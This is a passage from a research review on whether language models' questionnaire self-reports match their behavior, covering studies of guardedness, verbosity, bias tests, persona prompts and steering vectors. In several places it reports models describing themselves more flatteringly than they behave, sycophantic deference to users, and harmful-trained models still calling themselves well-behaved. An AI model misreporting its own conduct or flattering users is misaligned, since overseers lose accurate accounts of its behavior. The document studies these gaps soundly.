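People and AI judges agreed fairly well, so the responses contained visible differences between models, but the self-reports mostly didn't match those differences. Guardedness is the clearest case, because people's ratings were more reliable for it than for any other factor. Claude Opus 4.6's self-reported guardedness was about two standard deviations below the average model's, but people rated it slightly more guarded than average.

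Self-reported guardedness might match behavior better when a request gives some reason for caution. On the four messages written to test guardedness, the correlation was +.35, with an interval from −.05 to .62. Contreras treats this only as an idea for further research because there were so few messages. An earlier version of the analysis showed a positive correlation across all the messages, but it disappeared when Contreras corrected an error in scoring opposite-worded items.

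Verbosity was the only factor with a sizable correlation between self-reports and behavior. Models that called themselves verbose did not write noticeably longer responses (a correlation of .12 with word count), but they offered further help more often (.35), so the self-report seems to reflect unrequested extras more than length.

### What 25 models can establish

With about 37 ratings per model, people's scores contained a good deal of error, so Contreras also corrected the correlations for unreliability. People's verbosity ratings had a reliability of only .31, while the self-reports were almost perfectly stable, so even a perfect link would have produced a correlation of about .56. Dividing the observed .40 by that maximum gives a corrected correlation of .71. For guardedness, the ratings' reliability was .62 and the maximum was about .78, so the correction only moves the correlation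 from −.14 to −.18. The corrected values for the other three factors lie between −.18 and .26.

Even after the correction, the estimates are uncertain because they come from only 25 models. Contreras's 95% interval for verbosity, before correction, runs from −.18 to .70, and confirming a true correlation of .40 would take about 50 models. The intervals for responsiveness and boldness reach .46 and .47, so links as strong as those usually found in people remain possible. The interval for guardedness ends at .16, which makes such a link unlikely. The models barely differed in deference. All scored below 2 on the 5-point scale, and the AI judges often disagreed about which responses were deferential.

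The average over the five factors is more precise, with an interval from −.07 to .18. The upper end is just below the range of .20 to .30 that Mischel described for people. If we allow for the unreliable ratings, an observed correlation of .18 would correspond to a true correlation of nearly .30. The experiment is therefore strong evidence against a close match between self-description and behavior, but it doesn't rule out a weak relationship as firmly.

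Several of the 25 models come from the same developers and probably share training methods, so the models are not fully independent. Leaving out one developer at a time did not reverse the sign of any correlation of .20 or more.

### Consistent answers can be consistently wrong

The questionnaire is highly reliable by the usual internal checks. Cronbach's alpha was at least .93 for every factor, and scores from the first 15 runs correlated at .965 or more with scores from the last 15. But these checks compare a model's answers only with its other answers, so they don't show whether the answers match its behavior. A model that always denies refusing ambiguous requests will have a reliable guardedness score even if it often refuses them.

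Contreras compared different models, whose self-descriptions differed clearly and stayed stable, so noise in the self-reports can't explain why they failed to predict behavior. Noise could explain the same failure in Kocielnik and colleagues' experiment, where Big Five scores hardly repeated across settings of the same model.

One possible explanation is that training teaches models to describe a helpful assistant consistently without making their behavior match the description. Question format may matter too. Models' rankings on Contreras's agreement items were unrelated to their rankings on situation items covering the same themes (average correlation −.07), which fits the gap Liu and colleagues found between questionnaires and forced-choice scenarios. Models may answer rating scales in a way that doesn't carry over to other kinds of prompts.

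### Why AI judges can make a questionnaire look valid

A developer who wants to check a questionnaire against behavior might use an AI judge, which is much cheaper than hiring people. For responsiveness, this would have overstated how well self-reports match behavior. Self-reports correlated at .53 with the AI judges' ratings but only .18 with people's, even though the AI judges and people agreed with each other at .59.

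The correlation between self-reports and judges' ratings rose to .67 when Contreras controlled for length, formatting and exclamation marks, so the judges were not simply rewarding long or heavily formatted responses. Contreras suggests that models and judges may have learned a similar idea of what a helpful assistant sounds like. If so, a model would describe itself as responsive because of its training, and a similarly trained judge would recognize that style in its responses. Adding more judges with the same standard would not correct for this, and their agreement would make the result look more trustworthy.

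The evidence for this explanation is limited. The difference between .53 and .18 is significant (p = .04), but it would not be after correcting for tests of all five factors. The judges also rated every response, while people rated about an eighth of them. Correcting for unreliability raises the correlation between self-reports and people's ratings from .18 to .26, which narrows the difference.

A single shared quality could also underlie all three measures. If so, self-reports and people's ratings should correlate at least as strongly as the product of the other two correlations, .53 × .59, or about .31. The observed correlation is only .18, but with 25 models the shortfall could be due to chance.

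The evidence that judges and people differ on verbosity is firmer. The judges' ratings correlated with word count at .87, and people's ratings at .44. So a judge may measure something narrower than the quality named in its instructions.

### Can models see what an item measures?

*Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (Song, Choi and colleagues, 2025) calculated how likely eight open models were to give particular responses to real questions. It used 104 questions from chatbot logs, advice columns and online forums, each with five ready-made responses. In earlier research, 681 people had rated how closely these responses matched their own thinking. A response counted as agreeable if people high in agreeableness tended to identify with it.

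A model's score for a trait *c* is the average log-probability of the responses that express it:

score(c) = average over questions *s* of [average over matching responses *r* of log P(r | s)]

Song and colleagues ranked each model's Big Five traits twice, once by these scores and once by its questionnaire answers. They did the same for ten basic values, including benevolence, power and hedonism.

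| Comparison of rankings | Big Five | Ten values |
|---|---|---|
| Long and short questionnaires | .77 | .74 |
| Long questionnaire and response probabilities | .26 | .31 |

These correlations show whether the traits a model reports most strongly are also the most prominent in its likely responses, but not whether the model that reports the most agreeableness is the most agreeable. The Big Five results for individual models are also very noisy, ranging from −.50 to .90. Two random rankings of five traits would correlate at .50 or more, in either direction, about 45% of the time.

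Song and colleagues suspected that the questionnaire answers were so much more coherent because the models could tell from the items which trait was being measured. They showed seven of the models an item and a trait definition, and asked whether the item measured that trait. They scored the answers with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a model misses correct matches or reports false ones. The average was .83 for the 44-item Big Five questionnaire but only .09 for the questions and responses from real life.

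They then rewrote the items to make the traits less obvious. For instance, "Is talkative" became a description of someone who keeps a conversation going after others have run out of things to say. The trait an item belonged to explained 49% of the variation in item scores in the original Big Five questionnaire and 24% after the rewriting. For the values questionnaire, the share fell from 53% to 43%, a drop that could be due to chance.

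Assistant training seems to make models respond more strongly to obvious wording. In four pairs of models, training raised the share of variation explained by the intended value from 42% to 61% on the original items, but left it at about 45% on the rewritten ones.

An answer can be true even when the respondent recognizes what the item measures. People can see that "is talkative" is about being talkative, and their answers are still informative about them. In the same material, people's questionnaire scores predicted which responses they identified with. But a model that recognizes what the items measure can produce a coherent profile without any matching tendency in its behavior. Telling models to answer as, for example, an older or a left-wing person also shifted their questionnaire values in roughly the same direction as the real differences between such groups. On a scale from −1 to 1,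 the average similarity was .60 for questionnaire values and −.03 for response probabilities.

The probability measure adds up the log-probabilities of all the words in a response, so longer responses score lower whatever they express. The gap between the rankings remained when Song and colleagues adjusted for length. The measure also covers only responses the model didn't write, and the model's own response could express the same trait in a different style.

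### Reference letters, housing and advice

A questionnaire can be most misleading when a model has learned which answers are unacceptable. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (Jung, Lutz and colleagues, 2025) gave 17 models established tests of sexism, racism and moral values, then three everyday tasks: writing reference letters for men and women, recommending neighborhoods to Black and white users, and giving advice on moral dilemmas. One model followed the task instructions too poorly to include, leaving 16.

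None of the tests predicted behavior well. The correlations were negative for sexism and racism, so models that gave less prejudiced answers tended to show more bias in the tasks. The correlations for the moral values were negative or weakly positive. Jung and colleagues suggest that a blunt item such as "Women are too easily offended" triggers safety training, while a request for a reference letter does not.

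Model size could explain part of the racism result. The housing score compares how well-off the recommended neighborhoods are for white and Black users. A model can steer users by race only if it has learned which neighborhoods are richer, and one that recommends neighborhoods at random will look unbiased. Gemma 3 1B, the smallest model, had a bias score of almost exactly zero. Larger models may have learned more about cities and also be better at rejecting racist statements, which would produce a negative correlation.

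The sexism score has a more serious problem, which is that its list of "communal" words, supposedly typical of descriptions of women, includes "her" and "him." The score compares how often letters for men and women use certain groups of words, including this one. Because "her" corresponds to both "him" and "his," letters about women would contain more of the two listed pronouns even if the letters were otherwise identical. This makes the test a poor guide to whether the questionnaire predicts sexist writing.

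Models that scored higher on the sexism questionnaire also tended to score higher on the racism questionnaire (.47), as people do. The two behavioral scores correlated at only about .10, calculated from Jung and colleagues' averages for each model. That estimate is rough because both tasks had flaws, but it is lower than the questionnaires alone would have suggested.

### Tasks that bring out the trait in people

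Whether a trait shows in conversation also depends on what the conversation is about. In *Can LLM "Self-report"?*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2024) built 500 chatbots with different personality designs and questioned whether self-report scales could measure those designed personalities. According to a summary in *ActTraitBench* (Yang, Miao and colleagues, 2026), the relationship between the chatbots' self-reports and the personalities people perceived in them varied from task to task. A mismatch between self-reports and perceived personality may therefore mean only that the task gave the trait little chance to appear.

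Yang and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by testing their tasks on people first. They wrote short situations for particular aspects of the Big Five, such as sociability or trust, and kept the 11 in which people's choices correlated with their questionnaire scores. Participants gave a number from 0 to 99, such as how many points to share, and then explained their choice. GPT-5.4 scored each reply from 1 to 5 for the trait. In a check of 200 replies, 98.5% of its scores were within one point of the scores people gave, so an AI judge can work well when the task is narrow and the scoring rules are detailed.

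In people, the correlations between a trait and its tasks ranged from .38 to .56. These correlations are probably somewhat inflated because the researchers dropped the tasks that didn't work. Fourteen models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, then answered the questionnaire and did the same tasks.

Yang and colleagues focus on the size of the gap between the two scores, measured as the mean squared difference across the five traits. The gap was .445 for people, .189 for the small Qwen3-1.7B and 1.834 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Qwen3-1.7B's small gap is little evidence of self-knowledge, because the model answered near the middle of the scale in both settings.

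Calculated from the reported averages, the correlation across models between questionnaire and task scores is .45 for conscientiousness, −.42 for neuroticism and within .2 of zero for the other three traits. None of these is reliable, because with 14 models a correlation has to exceed about .53 to be significant. The neuroticism scores suggest that the models described themselves flatteringly, since they averaged 2.2 on the questionnaire but 3.2 in the tasks. The models did not exaggerate every desirable trait, as their two averages for openness were almost equal.

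The researchers also told the models to adopt personalities with a trait score of 4 or 2. In 12 of the 14 models, self-reports came closer to these targets than behavior did. Behavior still changed with the target, since its scores missed by an average of .32 to .92 points, while a fixed score would have missed the two targets by an average of at least 1 point. Asking the models to name their assigned traits and plan a consistent response before acting reduced the gap by 21%, so some of the mismatch may occur because models don't apply the description to the situation.

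### Which self-descriptions hold up?

The evidence that self-reports match behavior is strongest for verbosity, and conscientiousness is worth testing again in a larger set of models. Guardedness, extraversion, agreeableness and openness show little sign of agreement, and the estimates for neuroticism, sexism and racism are in the opposite direction from the one expected. Responsiveness and boldness remain uncertain because 25 models are too few to rule out a modest link.

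Models may describe neutral habits more accurately than habits their training treats as good or bad, but the evidence is mixed. Contreras proposes this to explain why self-reports matched behavior better for verbosity than for guardedness, and it fits Jung and colleagues' explanation of the prejudice tests. However, boldness seems no more morally loaded than verbosity and showed almost no agreement, while conscientiousness is a flattering trait and had the highest correlation in Yang and colleagues' tasks. Models also don't always describe easily observed habits accurately, since people and judges agreed most about guardedness.

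Specific questions don't guarantee accurate answers either. Fish and colleagues' surveys about risk predicted how risky models' advice was, but Contreras's items about refusals were just as direct and didn't predict behavior. *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026) derives models' traits from records of many agent runs instead of self-descriptions.

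## What do correlations between traits imply about correlations between behaviors?

Correlations between traits imply very little about correlations between behaviors when each questionnaire score only weakly predicts its own behavior, as is usual in language models. Suppose agreeableness and honesty scores correlate at .60, and each correlates at .20 with the matching behavior. The traits then add only .024 to the correlation between the two behaviors, and the rest of that correlation depends on things the questionnaire doesn't measure. Even if two behaviors are strongly correlated, changing one might not change the other, because a correlation doesn't show what causes it.

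### Deriving the link

Call a model's self-reported agreeableness T₁ and its self-reported honesty T₂. B₁ is how often it gives way to users, and B₂ is how often it answers honestly. All four are standardized, so that each has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 across models. Each behavior can then be split into a part that its trait predicts and a remainder:

B₁ = r₁T₁ + √(1 − r₁²) · E₁

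B₂ = r₂T₂ + √(1 − r₂²) · E₂

Here r₁ and r₂ are the predictive validities, and E₁ and E₂ are the standardized remainders. Let ρ be the correlation between the two trait scores and κ the correlation between the two remainders. The derivation assumes that neither remainder correlates with either trait score.

For standardized scores, a correlation is just the average of their product. Multiplying B₁ by B₂ gives four terms. One contains T₁T₂, which averages ρ, and another contains E₁E₂, which averages κ. The other two multiply a trait by a remainder and average zero. The correlation between the behaviors is therefore

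r₁r₂ρ + κ√((1 − r₁²)(1 − r₂²))

The first term is the traits' contribution. The second comes from everything else that affects both behaviors, such as a model's size or its grasp of the task. The table shows the result when ρ is .60 and both traits have the same validity. In the last two columns, κ ranges from −1 to +1.

| Validity of each trait | Traits' contribution | Lowest possible correlation between behaviors | Highest possible |
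|---|---|---|---|
| .20 | .024 | −.94 | .98 |
| .40 | .096 | −.74 | .94 |
| .60 | .216 | −.42 | .86 |
| .80 | .384 | .02 | .74 |
| .90 | .486 | .30 | .68 |

A trait correlation of .60 doesn't guarantee that the behaviors are even positively correlated unless both validities reach about .79. Human questionnaires rarely come close to that level for a single behavior.

It is unrealistic to expect the remainders to correlate perfectly, but even a modest κ is enough to outweigh the traits. A model that drops correct answers when a user objects will probably also tell users other things they want to hear, which could make κ negative. If the traits correlate at +.60, the validities are .20, and κ is −.30, the behaviors correlate at −.26. If κ is instead +.30, perhaps because larger models do better on both tests, the behaviors correlate at +.31.

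If κ is zero, the behaviors correlate at .024, and a researcher would need about 13,600 models for an 80% chance of detecting that correlation. With validities of .40, about 850 models would be enough. The two correlations can also match exactly even when the traits predict behavior poorly. If κ is also .60, the behaviors correlate at .60 whatever the validity, as long as it is the same for both traits.

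A developer can check the assumption behind the formula by measuring the correlation between self-reported agreeableness and honest answers. If the two are related only through self-reported honesty, this correlation should be r₂ρ, or .12 in the first row of the table. If it is −.30 instead, the formula doesn't apply, and the measured correlation is more useful to the developer than the correlation between the two questionnaire scores.

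Some experiments find high validities. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026) correlated agreeableness with sycophancy across the personas that each of 13 models played. The correlation was .85 in OLMo 3 7B, .01 in Qwen 3 0.6B and −.29 in Yi 6B Chat. If a second trait in OLMo predicted another behavior with the same validity and correlated with agreeableness at .60, the correlation between the two behaviors would have to be between .16 and .71. If the second trait's validity were only .20, the range would be −.41 to .62, so predicting one behavior well does not guarantee that the behaviors correlate positively. The high validities may also depend on a few extreme personas. Using ranks instead of raw scores, which gives extreme values less influence, lowers OLMo's correlation to .69 and Phi-4 Mini's from .68 to .40.

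### What happened when people took both kinds of test

Psychologists have given many questionnaires and tasks to the same people, and the two kinds of test produced different correlations. In *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits*, Frey, Pedroni and colleagues (2017) tested 1,507 adults in Basel and Berlin on 39 measures of risk-taking. Twenty-two came from questionnaires, with items such as how likely the person would be to go white-water rafting. Nine came from tasks such as the Columbia Card Task, and most of these tasks paid real money. The other eight were reports of how often people did risky things, such as smoking or gambling.

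The table shows the average correlation within and between these groups.

| | Questionnaires | Tasks | Reported activities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questionnaires | .20 | .06 | .13 |
| Tasks | .06 | .08 | .03 |
| Reported activities | .13 | .03 | .18 |

Questionnaires correlated moderately with one another, but the tasks barely correlated with the questionnaires or with each other, so someone who took big risks in one task was only slightly more likely to do so in another. When Frey and colleagues ranked everyone from most to least risk-taking on each task and averaged each person's ranks, the averages looked almost the same as if the rankings had been random.

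With average validities of .06 and an average correlation of .20 between questionnaires, the formula gives a rough estimate of .0007 for the traits' contribution to the correlation between tasks. That is less than a hundredth of the observed .08, so almost all of the small correlation between tasks came from something else. One source seems to be the task format, since the only factor that several tasks shared involved choosing between lotteries with stated odds.

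Noise accounts for some of the gap. When people repeated the tests after six months, their new scores correlated with their old ones at .68 for questionnaires and .46 for tasks. Correcting for this raised the correlations, but questionnaires and tasks remained clearly separate. Frey and colleagues found a general factor of risk preference, which was very stable over the six months (.85). It explained much of the variation in questionnaires and reported activities, but little or none in the tasks.

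All 39 tests were supposed to measure risk-taking, which made agreement more likely. Eisenberg, Bissett and colleagues (2019), in *Uncovering the structure of self-regulation through data-driven ontology discovery*, looked beyond risk-taking. They gave 22 questionnaires and 37 tasks to 522 people online, calculated 193 scores, and tried to predict each score from the others. Questionnaire scores and task scores could not predict each other, so the researchers analyzed them separately.

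The questionnaires produced 12 factors and the tasks produced five. Most of the questionnaire factors were familiar concepts, such as agreeableness, impulsivity and financial risk-taking. The task factors included how quickly people process information, how much they discount delayed rewards and how much evidence they gather before responding. The two lists have no obvious correspondence. Someone who knew how impulsivity correlated with agreeableness on the questionnaires wouldn't know which two task factors to look at.

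Pooling the tasks made their scores reliable but not much better at predicting outcomes such as drinking, smoking and income. Scores on the five task factors correlated at .82 on average when people repeated the tests, yet they explained only about 1% of the variation in these outcomes, compared with about 10% for the questionnaire factors. Eisenberg and colleagues caution that people reported the outcomes themselves. Someone may call themselves impulsive because they know they drink heavily, in which case the questionnaire partly measures the drinking it is supposed to predict.

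Tasks can also correlate for reasons unrelated to the trait they are named after. In the same study, scores on a fishing game meant to measure risk-taking grouped with scores on working memory and decision-making, and were unrelated to self-reported risk-taking. Similarly, a language model's high score on the Columbia Card Task may come from bad arithmetic. If a second task, such as one measuring calibration, also depends on arithmetic, models that are bad at arithmetic will look both reckless and poorly calibrated. κ would then be large even though neither questionnaire trait contributed to the correlation between the tasks.

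The choice of questionnaire or task also matters. In *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025) analyzed 358 measures of risk preference from 579,114 people and found that stability over time varied considerably both between the three kinds of measure and within each kind.

We can't assume these human averages hold for language models. The same training affects nearly everything a model does, so behaviors could be much more strongly correlated across models than across people. But that would make κ larger, and we still couldn't detect the increase from the questionnaire.

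### What is known about the structure of models' behavior

Researchers have studied correlations between models' questionnaire answers far more than correlations between their behaviors. *Identifying Personality Factors in Large Language Models using a Psycho-Lexical Approach* is one attempt to fill this gap. Researchers who use the psycho-lexical approach assume that everyday language has words for the important differences between individuals, so they start with personality adjectives and find which ones correlate. Psychologists identified the Big Five traits in humans the same way.

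The study ran 400 interview-like conversations with various models, rated the models' behavior on common personality adjectives, and factor-analyzed the ratings. It found five stable factors, named Antagonism, Spirit, Conscientiousness, Negative Introversion and Simple-Mindedness. Conscientiousness shares its name with a Big Five trait, and psychologists often use antagonism to mean low agreeableness, but as a set the five factors differ from the human Big Five.

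These factors describe the impression a model makes in an interview, which may not carry over to how it handles budgets or moral dilemmas. The ratings can also correlate because a rater who finds a reply rude may mark it as cold and arrogant too, without separate evidence for each. And because the 400 conversations come from a smaller number of models, the correlations mix differences between models with differences between conversations. Two traits can correlate positively across models but negatively across conversations with the same model, or the reverse.

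Results from specific tasks suggest that behaviors described by the same name can be unrelated. In the experiment by Fish and colleagues, models' lottery choices did not predict how risky their advice was. The main analysis included only models that met minimum standards of competence and consistency, so confusion or random answers are a less likely explanation. In Affonso's games, by contrast, cooperation and trust followed similar patterns across models.

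No published study seems to have compared the full table of correlations between questionnaire traits with the full table for behaviors in the same models. Jung and colleagues' tests of prejudice allow this comparison for only one pair, sexism and racism. The two correlated more strongly on the questionnaires than in behavior, but both behavioral tests had serious flaws.

### How existing data could supply the comparison

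Some researchers have already measured both traits and behavior, but often in too few models. Han and colleagues gave the same twelve models both the questionnaires and the behavioral tasks. Liu and colleagues have questionnaire scores and scenario choices for 20 matching patterns in nine models, which would allow comparisons across 190 pairs of patterns. Their behavioral scores are reliable, since profiles from two halves of the scenarios correlated at .93. But with nine models, a correlation has to exceed about .67 to be significant. The comparison might also depend on the setting, because a model's profiles in different types of scenario correlated at only .76 on average, and at .37 in the worst case.

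Contreras has released all the responses and ratings for 25 models, so that dataset is a better starting point. The five factors form ten pairs. For each pair, a researcher could calculate one correlation from the models' self-reports and another from people's ratings of the models' responses, then check whether the pairs with high correlations in the self-reports also have high correlations in the ratings. To see how easily chance could produce the match, the researcher could shuffle the factor labels on one set of correlations and repeat the comparison. Five labels have 120 possible orders, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/120, or about .008.

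Self-reported guardedness allows a specific test because it was almost unrelated to the other four factors, with no correlation larger than .09 in either direction. If behavior has the same structure, models that people rate as more cautious should be no less bold and no more deferential than others. It would be surprising if caution and boldness were unrelated in conversation, so testing this pair could give clear evidence for or against the questionnaire.

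One problem the analysis would have to deal with is that each person rated a response on all five factors at once, so an overall impression could have affected every score. To avoid this, the researcher could take each model's guardedness score from half of its responses and its boldness score from the other half, with different people rating each half.

Second, the ratings contain a lot of error. Human ratings of verbosity and deference each had a reliability of .31, so even if the two behaviors were perfectly correlated, the ratings would correlate at only about .31. The AI judges rated more responses, which reduces this noise, but any standards they share could make separate qualities seem connected. With 25 models, the observed correlation can easily fall anywhere from −.40 to +.40 even when the true correlation is zero.

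A match between the tables wouldn't show that the questionnaire traits produce the pattern in behavior. At Contreras's average validity of .09, a correlation of .60 between two traits would contribute only about .005 to the correlation between the two behaviors. Most of the match would have to come from κ, for example because training methods that link two self-descriptions also link the two behaviors. The match could still help predict which behaviors go together in a new model trained the same way, but it would be a weak basis for predicting the effect of an edit.

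### Two causes of the same correlation

Imagine two families of assistants in which agreeableness and honesty scores correlate at .60. To keep the example simple, assume the scores measure both traits accurately.

In the first family, both traits depend on how much consideration the model has for the user, C:

A = √.6 · C + √.4 · U

H = √.6 · C + √.4 · V

Agreeableness (A) and honesty (H) each have a loading of √.6 on a shared factor, C. U affects only agreeableness, and V affects only honesty. C, U and V are independent and standardized, so the correlation between A and H is √.6 × √.6, or .60.

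In the second family, agreeableness depends only on warmth, W, and honesty only on frankness, F. Nothing inside a finished model connects the two. They go together because some companies do more assistant training, D, than others, and that training happens to increase both:

A = W = √.6 · D + √.4 · U

H = F = √.6 · D + √.4 · V

The correlation is again .60, and we cannot distinguish the families from these two scores alone. In a finished model, C still affects both traits, whereas D affected them only during the model's development. A developer can therefore change both traits in the first kind of model by changing C, but in the second kind can change W without changing F.

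The table compares edits that each raise agreeableness by one standard deviation.

| Edit | Change in honesty, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| First family, raising consideration (C) | +1.0 |
| First family, raising only what is specific to agreeableness (U) | 0 |
| Second family, raising warmth (W) | 0 |
| Forecast from the correlation | +.6 |

The forecast is wrong for all three edits. It correctly predicts the average honesty of a different, unedited model whose agreeableness is one standard deviation higher, but the developer wants to know what happens when the same model changes. In the first family, raising C by about 1.29 standard deviations raises both agreeableness and honesty by 1, because they depend equally on C. The forecast of +.6 would be right only if the edit changed C and U in the same proportions in which they normally vary.

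So the method of editing also matters. In the second family, a developer who tested only a persona prompt asking for warmth might conclude that the traits were independent, then be surprised by a side effect after another round of assistant training.

A third possibility is that one trait causes the other. If agreeableness directly raises honesty with a coefficient of .60, then making a model one unit more agreeable raises its honesty by .60, as forecast. But making the model more honest doesn't change its agreeableness, even though the correlation is the same in both directions.

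With realistic validities, the questionnaire could also miss a side effect altogether. Suppose an edit for warmth makes a model more deferential in ways the questionnaire doesn't measure. The model might give in to users more often and answer less honestly, even as its agreeableness and honesty scores rise. The edit would have acted on the remainders E₁ and E₂, which account for 96% of the variation in behavior when validity is .20.

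The correlations found so far don't show whether the traits share a cause. Han and colleagues found human-like links between traits in tuned models but fewer of them in base models. Training may have created a shared cause that an edit could now change, or it may have shifted several separate tendencies at once. Either explanation could also account for the single dimension that Plisiecki and colleagues found across 45 questionnaires. Research on human intelligence faces a similar question. Frey and colleagues note that one general factor accounts for about half of the variation in people's scores on cognitive tests, yet researchers still dispute what produces it after decades of work.

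If two scores rise and fall together across one model's settings, differences in training like those in the second family can't explain it, because every setting has the same training history. Differences in temperature or system prompt still could. To test whether one trait affects the other, a developer would have to hold those fixed, change one trait deliberately and measure the other.

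## When one trait is changed, do questionnaire answers and behavior change together?

Questionnaire answers and behavior often change together when a developer trains a model on examples of a behavior, though some models that become harmful through training still describe themselves as well-behaved. A persona prompt can greatly change a model's questionnaire answers while barely changing its behavior.

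### Personas that changed the answers

In their third experiment, Han and colleagues gave twelve tuned models two personas, one agreeable and one high in self-regulation. They built each persona from keywords for the trait and wrote it into the prompt in three styles borrowed from earlier research. The models then repeated both questionnaires and did the sycophancy task with the agreeable persona or the Columbia Card Task with the self-regulated one. Human studies link agreeableness to more sycophancy and self-regulation to less risk-taking.

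The results are regression coefficients, and the regression runs backward, using the scores to guess whether a model had the persona. If *p* is the probability that it did, the equation for the questionnaires is

log[p / (1 − p)] = a + b₁z₁ + b₂z₂ + … + b₆z₆

where each *z* is a standardized trait score and each *b* its coefficient. Han and colleagues also controlled for the model, the temperature and the prompt. A coefficient of 3.95 for agreeableness means that scoring one standard deviation higher multiplies the odds that the persona was present by e^3.95, or about 52. For the tasks, the equation contains only one score. A coefficient of .03 multiplies the odds by 1.03, so the task score says almost nothing about whether the model had the persona.

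The table gives the range of coefficients over the three prompting styles.

| | Agreeable persona | Self-regulated persona |
|---|---|---|
| Target trait on the questionnaire | 3.6 to 4.4 | 2.2 to 2.9 |
| Behavior in the task | −.05 to .32 (sycophancy) | −.14 to .20 (risk-taking) |

The coefficient of .32 for sycophancy was statistically significant, so the personas probably made the models a little more deferential under at least one prompting style. The increase was at most about a third of a standard deviation. None of the coefficients for risk-taking was significant.

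An agreeable character could still keep its position on a moral dilemma, so the persona gave the models little guidance for the task. Personas had much larger effects in Sakai and colleagues' games, where the descriptions implied how to play.

### Spillover within the questionnaire

The same experiment tests whether correlations between traits predict how the other traits change after an edit. Based on the correlations in the unedited tuned models, a developer might have expected the self-regulated persona to raise four of the Big Five traits and lower the fifth, neuroticism.

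| Trait | Link with self-regulation in unedited models | Coefficient with the self-regulated persona |
|---|---|---|
| Conscientiousness | positive | 4.2 to 4.8 |
| Agreeableness | positive | −1.8 to −1.1 |
| Openness | positive | −2.8 to −2.2 |
| Extraversion | positive | small, often not significant |
| Neuroticism | negative | small, often not significant |

Only conscientiousness followed the earlier pattern, and its coefficient was larger than the one for self-regulation. The keywords for self-regulation may have been more similar to the conscientiousness items than to the items on the self-regulation questionnaire. The agreeable persona had no consistent effect on self-regulation, with coefficients from −.44 to .50.

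Han and colleagues conclude that the self-regulated persona reduced agreeableness and openness, but the coefficients alone can't establish that. Each one describes a trait's relation to the persona with the other five traits held fixed. A simplified case with two traits shows how misleading the sign can be. Suppose the traits correlate at ρ both with and without the persona, and the persona raises them by *d*₁ and *d*₂ standard deviations. If the scores are roughly normal, the coefficients are

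b₁ = (d₁ − ρd₂) / (1 − ρ²)

b₂ = (d₂ − ρd₁) / (1 − ρ²)

Suppose the correlation between conscientiousness and agreeableness, ρ, is .60, and the persona raises conscientiousness by 2 standard deviations and agreeableness by 0.5. The coefficient for agreeableness is then (0.5 − 1.2) / .64, or −1.09. It is negative because agreeableness rose by less than the 1.2 standard deviations that the correlation implies.

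The formula gives a coefficient of zero if the persona raised agreeableness by exactly the 1.2 standard deviations that the correlation implies. With six traits, the same holds for every trait except the target. The large coefficients for conscientiousness, openness and agreeableness are therefore evidence that the persona moved the traits in different proportions from their ordinary variation within a model. They don't show whether agreeableness and openness scores fell or just rose less than expected. Comparing average scores with and without the persona would settle that, and Han and colleagues have released their data.

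### What steering does to the other traits

A steering vector adds no text to the model's input, so any spillover has to come from the vector itself or from how the model processes it. Blas, Jia and Ferrara (2026), in *Psychological Steering of Large Language Models*, measured this spillover in 13 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters.

They built each vector from 1,000 short first-person statements, half expressing the trait and half its opposite. They steered each trait both up and down at ten evenly spaced strengths, from zero to the setting that had shifted the trait most while the text stayed fluent, and scored all five traits each time. The scores came from answers to open-ended questions, such as what the model would do if it saw children throwing rocks at a tied-up dog, so they are closer to measures of stated intentions than to personality questionnaire scores or measures of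 behavior in a task.

Blas and colleagues compared the models with a theory of human personality in which agreeableness, conscientiousness and low neuroticism tend to go together, as do extraversion and openness. The table shows how many models reproduced each relationship.

| Pair of traits | Expected direction | Models that matched, out of 13 |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness and conscientiousness | positive | 10 |
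| Neuroticism and agreeableness | negative | 9 |
| Extraversion and openness | positive | 4 |
| Neuroticism and conscientiousness | negative | 1 |

No model matched on all four pairs, and the overall rate was 46%. That rate is better than it sounds, because a pair counted as a match only if the relationship had the expected sign in all four cases, with each trait steered in each direction. If the signs were independent coin tosses, all four would be right about 6% of the time. They are probably not independent, so the true chance rate is probably higher.

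Neuroticism and conscientiousness were the clearest exception. One possible reason is that a text classifier rated each reply without the question as input, so it could have scored an anxious reply about checking everything twice as conscientious.

The sizes of these shifts can't be compared with human trait correlations. Blas and colleagues report a "leakage" score, based on the correlations between the target trait and the other traits as the steering gets stronger. It was .4 in Qwen3-8B and .7 in Qwen3-1.7B. The score reflects how steadily the other traits move, but not how far. If extraversion rises by three points and openness by a tenth of a point, both in a straight line, the two correlate at 1. They also excluded trends that were far from a straight line, which removed about 44% of those for non-target traits. A developer would need to know how many points openness changes for each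 point of extraversion, which the leakage score doesn't show.

### Why two ways of building a vector could spill over differently

Other steering experiments have produced conflicting evidence on whether the traits are separate inside a model. Frising and Balcells (2025), in *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, had Llama 3.3 70B answer a Big Five questionnaire as each of 406 fictional characters. They used regression to find the direction in the model's activations that best predicted each trait score. The five directions were nearly at right angles to one another, which suggests that steering along one should barely affect the others.

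The study steered only extraversion and did not report results for the other four traits. The steering vector shifted the model from choosing introverted statements about itself to choosing extraverted ones, but it had no effect when the prompt also described an extraverted character. It also had little effect on open-ended answers.

Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2025), in *Activation-Space Personality Steering*, found much more overlap. They built their vectors from the average difference between high- and low-trait texts, and three dimensions accounted for 93 to 96% of the variation among the five vectors. For five unrelated vectors of equal length, the figure would be 60%, or 75% if the researchers first subtracted the average vector. They also reported scores only for the trait they were steering.

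The way the researchers built the vectors could explain the disagreement. Suppose a model represents agreeableness along one direction, *u*_A, and conscientiousness along another at right angles to it, *u*_C. In the example texts, characters who score one point higher on agreeableness also score *k* points higher on conscientiousness. The difference between the averages is then proportional to

v = u_A + k·u_C

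Adding this vector also raises conscientiousness, even though the model represents the two traits separately. A regression that predicts agreeableness from the activations can isolate *u*_A, because *u*_C adds no information about agreeableness beyond what *u*_A provides.

Some of the spillover may come from the example texts. Blas and colleagues built their vectors from a difference of averages, and Llama-3.1-8B generated all of their statements. If its agreeable characters also sounded conscientious, the vectors would carry that association into every model the researchers tested. A developer could check this by choosing high- and low-agreeableness examples that are equally conscientious, rebuilding the vector and measuring both traits again.

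### Training on choices changes the self-description

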